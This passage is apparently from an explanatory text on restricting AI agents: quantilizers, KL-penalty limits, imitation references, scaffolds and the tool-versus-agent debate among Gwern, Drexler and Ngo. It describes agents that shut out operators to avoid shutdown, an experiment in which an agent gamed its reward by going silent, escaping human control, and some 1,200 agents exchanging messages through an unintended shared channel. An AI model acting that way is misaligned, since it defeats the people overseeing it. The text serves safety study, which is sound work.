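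If wobbly bricks are harmless, killing the operator hardly helps, and it becomes likely only in towers of around 10²⁰ bricks. If the operator would knock over a tower with a wobbly brick in it, the result is very different. With the operator alive, one of the four actions works at each step. With the operator dead, wobbly bricks work too, so the chance of success doubles at every later step. Among the sequences that succeed, the odds that the agent has killed the operator are about

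4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2ᴺ

The probability passes 50 per cent at 65 bricks and is above 99 per cent at 75. For 1,000 bricks, Kwa calculates that safety training would have to reduce the probability of pressing the button to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The source builds a 75-brick tower without killing anyone only about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts, so a quantilizer that always succeeds needs a q so small that Taylor's bound guarantees nothing. The problem is this severe because the toy model's source is very bad at building towers. A source that placed normal bricks 99 per cent of the time and wobbly ones otherwise would complete almost half its towers safely. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that people can already do fairly well.

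Repeated decisions cause a related problem. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps, and the source takes each of them one time in 100, so it completes the plan one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately could take all three with certainty. If it chose among complete plans with the same q, it would pick the harmful one at most one time in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the method to whole sequences of decisions and finds that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than computing the best one.

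### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

In reinforcement learning for language models, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and a reference policy ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/ρ(x))

The unit is the nat. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the policy that does best under such a penalty. It gives each output x, with reward r(x), a probability proportional to

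ρ(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that the reference never produces stays impossible, and any other becomes more likely as its reward rises.

Suppose the delivery robot picks one table at the start and keeps to it. Its reference policy is "always deliver", except for a one in a million chance of picking the table that shuts the door on the attendant. Shutting the door is worth 3.7 parcels more. With β = 1, this advantage multiplies the odds of shutting the door by about 42, so the robot almost never does it. With β = 0.2 and the same reward for staying on, it multiplies them by more than a hundred million, and the robot shuts the door 99 per cent of the time.

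A limit on KL divergence is looser than a quantilizer's limit because it restricts an average over plans rather than each plan separately. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 differs from its source by 10 nats and can raise a one in a million chance of harm to at most 2.2 per cent. An agent limited only by the same 10 nats of KL divergence can raise it to 76 per cent.

The penalty can also fail when the reward contains large mistakes, a problem that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied for heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose size grows quickly as they become rarer. Suppose the reward overrates one output in a million by 1,000 points, and one in a million million by a million points. An agent that otherwise copies its reference could exploit either mistake:

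| Overrated output | How often the agent produces it | Reward gained | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 10 | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a million million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

The rarer mistake produces a hundred times more reward with a quarter of the KL divergence, but the outputs are no better in reality. If the errors grew slowly instead, say to 14 and 28 points, the gains would be only 0.14 and 0.03.

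The last column gives the measure that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed to penalise instead, the chi-squared divergence, Σ π(x)²/ρ(x) − 1. Because it squares the agent's probability, it penalises very rare outputs heavily, and the penalty for the rarer mistake is now 10,000 times that for the other. It also limits harm more tightly. The quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 has a chi-squared divergence of 22,025, and an agent limited only to that divergence can raise the one in a million chance to about 15 per cent.

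### When the reference is only an imitation

All these calculations assume that the reference is the trusted policy. In practice it is a model that has learned to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to this imitator even when its divergence from the people's own policy is infinite. This can happen when the agent takes an action that people would never take but to which the imitator gives a small probability.

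Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some new event happens, and maximum reward-seeking after that. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second explanation has at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. Once the event happens, the agent can seek reward without restraint for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

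More data helps very little, because it rules out only events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that could secure its reward permanently by escaping human control. A KL limit would have to be fairly tight to stop the agent from doing this, even if the people it imitates never would.

The researchers tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, so the researchers set a fixed KL budget for each conversation.

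With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the imitator assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what remained. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success. Another language model rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons at 20 nats and 85 per cent at 10.

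Making the conversations longer with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats silence became more frequent. A small divergence per word is therefore little reassurance about a long conversation. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It did not test whether seeking power is simple in this sense, and a silent teacher gains no power.

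Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose one model of the delivery robot's trainer assigns 90 per cent to delivering and 10 per cent to shutting the door, while another assigns 99 per cent to delivering and 1 per cent to waiting. The cautious reference assigns 90 per cent to delivering, zero to shutting the door or waiting, and the remaining 10 per cent to asking for help. As long as a correct model of the trainer is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this reference stays at least as close to the trainer.

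The theory also implies that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a system like a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this when a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

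## Does a restricted component stay restricted inside a larger system?

A guarantee about a quantilizer or a short-sighted agent covers only that system, and companies rarely use a model without a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its instructions. The scaffold can supply what the designers left out of the model, so the combination may follow policies that none of its parts could follow alone.

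A one-bit signal between two restricted components can be enough to let them avoid being shut down. Suppose two delivery robots share a corridor, and an attendant who gets in switches off both. The first has a camera but no door closer, and the second has a door closer but no camera. Their best option is to deliver in every round, which is worth 5.3 parcels each, or 10.5 together. An engineer then adds a wire that lets the first robot signal the second when the attendant is coming. The second can now shut the door at the right moment and delivers 9 parcels. The first delivers 10 because it never has to stop, and the attendant can no longer switch off either robot.

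### From text predictor to agent

The same thing happens on a larger scale when developers build an agent around a model that only predicts text. On its own, the model turns one piece of text into another, and a person decides what to do with the result. It can describe how to keep an attendant out of a corridor, but it can't do it. Each added part changes what is possible:

1. **A loop.** The scaffold calls the model every round with the latest sensor readings. The system can now respond to events without waiting for someone to ask a question, but its responses are still only text.
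2. **Memory.** Suppose that blocking the door takes three different moves in the right order, that there are ten possible moves at each step, and that the corridor looks the same after each one. A model that sees only the corridor and doesn't choose at random must repeat one move, so it can produce just ten sequences. If the scaffold also shows it the moves so far, it can produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, including the one that blocks the door.
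3. **A code runner.** The scaffold executes any program the model writes. What the system can do now depends on the computer's permissions. If the door controls are on the same network, the right text shuts the door. If the attendant's calendar is there too, reading it can replace a missing camera.
4. **A stated goal.** An instruction to deliver as many parcels as possible this year adds no new policies. It makes some of them much more likely, because the model tends to continue the text with steps that would serve the goal.

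Memory also weakens limits on how long a model can work. A model that can work for only ten minutes per call can do a week's work in 1,000 calls if it leaves notes for the next call each time.

The text predictor was trained to predict accurately, and an action such as shutting a door would not have helped with that. But the whole system has a goal that it can serve better by staying on, which gives it an incentive the predictor lacked. The code runner and the permissions give it the ability to act on that incentive. Whether it is disposed to do so depends on what the predictor tends to write when it has such a goal.

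The causal-path test works here only if the diagram covers the whole system. A diagram of the first robot alone has no path from its decisions to the off switch. The wire creates a path through the second robot and the door. Designers may also have to repeat the analysis. Lu and Bengio (2026) point out in *AI Safety* that a combination people have checked and made safe can itself become a component of a larger system.

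### Gwern's two arguments for agents

Developers could avoid this by not adding the scaffold. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gave two reasons to expect that they will add it.

The first is economic. If a person takes time h to approve a step and the machine takes time a to prepare it, making the machine k times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of

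(h + a)/(h + a/k)

However large k is, the speedup never exceeds (h + a)/h. If the person accounts for half the time, as in Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, the process can never run more than twice as fast.

The pressure to remove the person grows as the machine improves. Suppose the machine takes nine minutes to prepare an action and the person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, preparation takes 5.4 seconds, and removing the person makes the process about 12 times faster.

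People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

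Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data and computations. Suppose a robot has to find the heaviest load its motor can lift, somewhere between 0 and 100 kilograms, to within 0.1 kilograms. It would need roughly 1,000 trials if it picked weights at random, but only ten if it chose each weight to halve the remaining range.

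Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always take no action except reporting. The proof is correct, since enlarging a policy class can't lower the best value in it. But training may not find the best policy in the larger class, and Gwern grants that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. The larger class also contains the policies that stop people from switching the agent off.

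The argument about intelligence is a weaker case than the economic one for giving AI systems power over the outside world. Many of Gwern's examples are choices made inside a calculation, such as which part of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a hard question. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself in a simulated game. A tool with fixed hardware could do all of this. It would need outside actions only to collect new data. People could collect the data for it, but they would be slow, so the economic argument would apply again.

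### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a limited task with limited time and resources. Since one of these tasks is to develop new services, the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, so Drexler thought there was little to gain from building such an agent.

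Drexler accepts that survival and resources are useful for many goals, but only broad, long-lasting ones. A translation program, however intelligent, aims only to translate the current sentence, so gathering resources for the future would be wasted effort. He thinks optimising such a program more strongly would make it safer, as long as the optimisation also penalises computing use, because an efficient translator would have no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

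Drexler also denies that a collection of services would amount to one big agent. Services can compete or criticise one another's proposals, and there is no standard way to merge their goals into one. In response to Gwern's economic argument, he agrees that machines will take over decisions that need split-second timing. But he expects people to keep the strategic ones, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

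The arithmetic partly supports him. In the example with the faster machine, having a person approve every step makes the process 12 times slower, while having them approve a 100-step plan once adds one minute to a nine-minute process, which few companies would mind. But the person then approves the plan without seeing how the system will carry out each step.

Drexler does expect something like convergent goals to appear in the collection as a whole. He calls them tropisms, after plants' tendency to grow towards light. For example, people keep software they find useful, so it survives although no part of it plans to. He sees this as quite different from an agent with a will of its own. That distinction is less reassuring if companies keep whichever services customers find hardest to give up. Like the population-based training described earlier, this would select for long-term effects that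 no single service was trained to produce.

Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But he argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent.

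Ngo argued that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split this between services. If many services need the same abilities, merging them would also be more efficient. Something also has to coordinate the services on new tasks. This coordinator would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it might be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of limited services too, in which case they disagree mainly about how well such a design would perform.

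Drexler wrote that people could combine services into a general agent, that risky agent-like behaviour might emerge unplanned, and that agents built to make as much money as possible would be an especially difficult problem. He claimed that nobody would need to build such agents to get the benefits of advanced AI, not that services were safe by construction.

### The shift to agents since 2025

Companies have moved towards agents, as Gwern predicted. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides one measure of how useful these agents have become. It consists of 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good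 as the professional's.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Price changes have also favoured agents. An agent in a loop usually rereads its earlier work at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent processes 100,000 new tokens but rereads nearly five million. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut the price of such rereading by 75 per cent. In November, Anthropic offered a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If a process had spent half its time on a person's approvals and half on generating text, approvals would take about 71 per cent of the total time at the full 2.5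 times speed.

Anthropic reports that a single underlying model helped with large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. This counts against Drexler's expectation that different tasks would need differently specialised systems. The comparison with racing cars and buses suggests that a system built to do better at one task would do worse at others, but broad training has so far improved performance on many tasks at once.

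Every project in the Remote Labor Index is a service in Drexler's sense, with a brief, a set of files and a product to deliver. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people or waiting a long time for results. The rise on the index from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is therefore good evidence that agents can do limited jobs, but weak evidence about whether anyone needs an agent with a broad, long-term goal.

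The index also doesn't show that the agents needed to work independently. Testing this would require giving freelancers the same model as an adviser and comparing their work with the agents' on quality, time and cost. Even a large advantage for agents in design work might not carry over to uses that matter for safety, such as checking another AI's plans for hidden dangers, because a system can give a judgement without acting on it.

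The scores also do not measure power-seeking. The evaluators judge the finished work, so an agent that took over extra computers to produce it would score the same as one that did not. The experiment with shortcuts by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues is better evidence about power-seeking.

### Keeping the agency in readable code

If developers build agents anyway, they could put the goal and the final choice of action in code that people can read. Lu and Bengio describe such a design. A scaffold receives a goal, draws up a plan and proposes actions. A separate predictor, such as Scientist AI, estimates what each action would do, for example the chances that a software patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. A guardrail of ordinary code then allows the action, requires a new plan or refers the decision to a person.

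A system with readable code can still have an incentive to seek power. If the delivery robot's code picks the policy predicted to deliver the most parcels, it picks the one that shuts the door on the attendant. But the engineers can see the rule that leads to this choice and change it. They might exclude every policy that, according to the predictor, would make the robot harder to switch off, and the robot would then go back to always delivering.

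How much a system's code reveals about its behavior depends on which part of the system makes the choices. A scaffold might only prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out. That code is easy to read, but it reveals almost nothing about what the system will do, because the model makes all the important choices.

A safer scaffold would ask for many plans and let the readable code choose among them, but this requires a more accurate predictor. Suppose a model proposes 200 plans that would keep the attendant out, all worth more parcels than any acceptable plan, and the predictor has a 1 per cent chance of missing the problem in each. If its errors are independent, at least one bad plan gets through 87 per cent of the time. The code then picks a bad plan, because it chooses whichever plan is expected to yield the most parcels.

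Drexler's remedy is to have several different critics examine each plan and to let any one of them stop it. Three critics that each miss one bad plan in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If they were copies of the same model and missed the same plans, they would still miss one in ten. Drexler also recommends giving the services different information and no memory of earlier cases, so that they cannot easily collude.

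Components may be hard to keep separate in practice. Lu and Bengio recount that in 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work independently, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, at first through notes left in a shared service for installing software. That service gave the agents a channel and a common memory, although nobody had designed it to provide either. Like the wire between the two robots, it made possible policies that would not have appeared in an analysis of any single agent.

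### Can a developer keep a restriction that its rivals drop?

Gwern considers a world of tool AIs highly unstable, because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage over those who don't. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, since giving up increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Ngo answers that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice no longer has a function. Companies would then merge their separate systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

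Keeping people involved slows some industries much more than others, so both sides could be right about some of them. An hour of human review adds about a hundredth of 1 per cent to a year-long medical trial, but would be ruinous in high-frequency trading. Drexler notes that the law also typically requires human oversight in medicine. A company that keeps it therefore loses nothing to rivals bound by the same law.

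Developers do keep some restrictions voluntarily. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. So a company can limit a leading product and still sell it. But these safeguards limit help with dangerous tasks, which most customers never request, whereas a limit on acting without approval would affect nearly every customer who wants an agent.

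A developer's restraint may not be enough, because customers can add the parts it left out. If a company sells only text predictions, a competent programmer can add a simple loop, memory and code runner in an afternoon. The company can forbid this in its contracts and look for signs of it on its own servers, but it can no longer check if it has released the model's weights for anyone to download.
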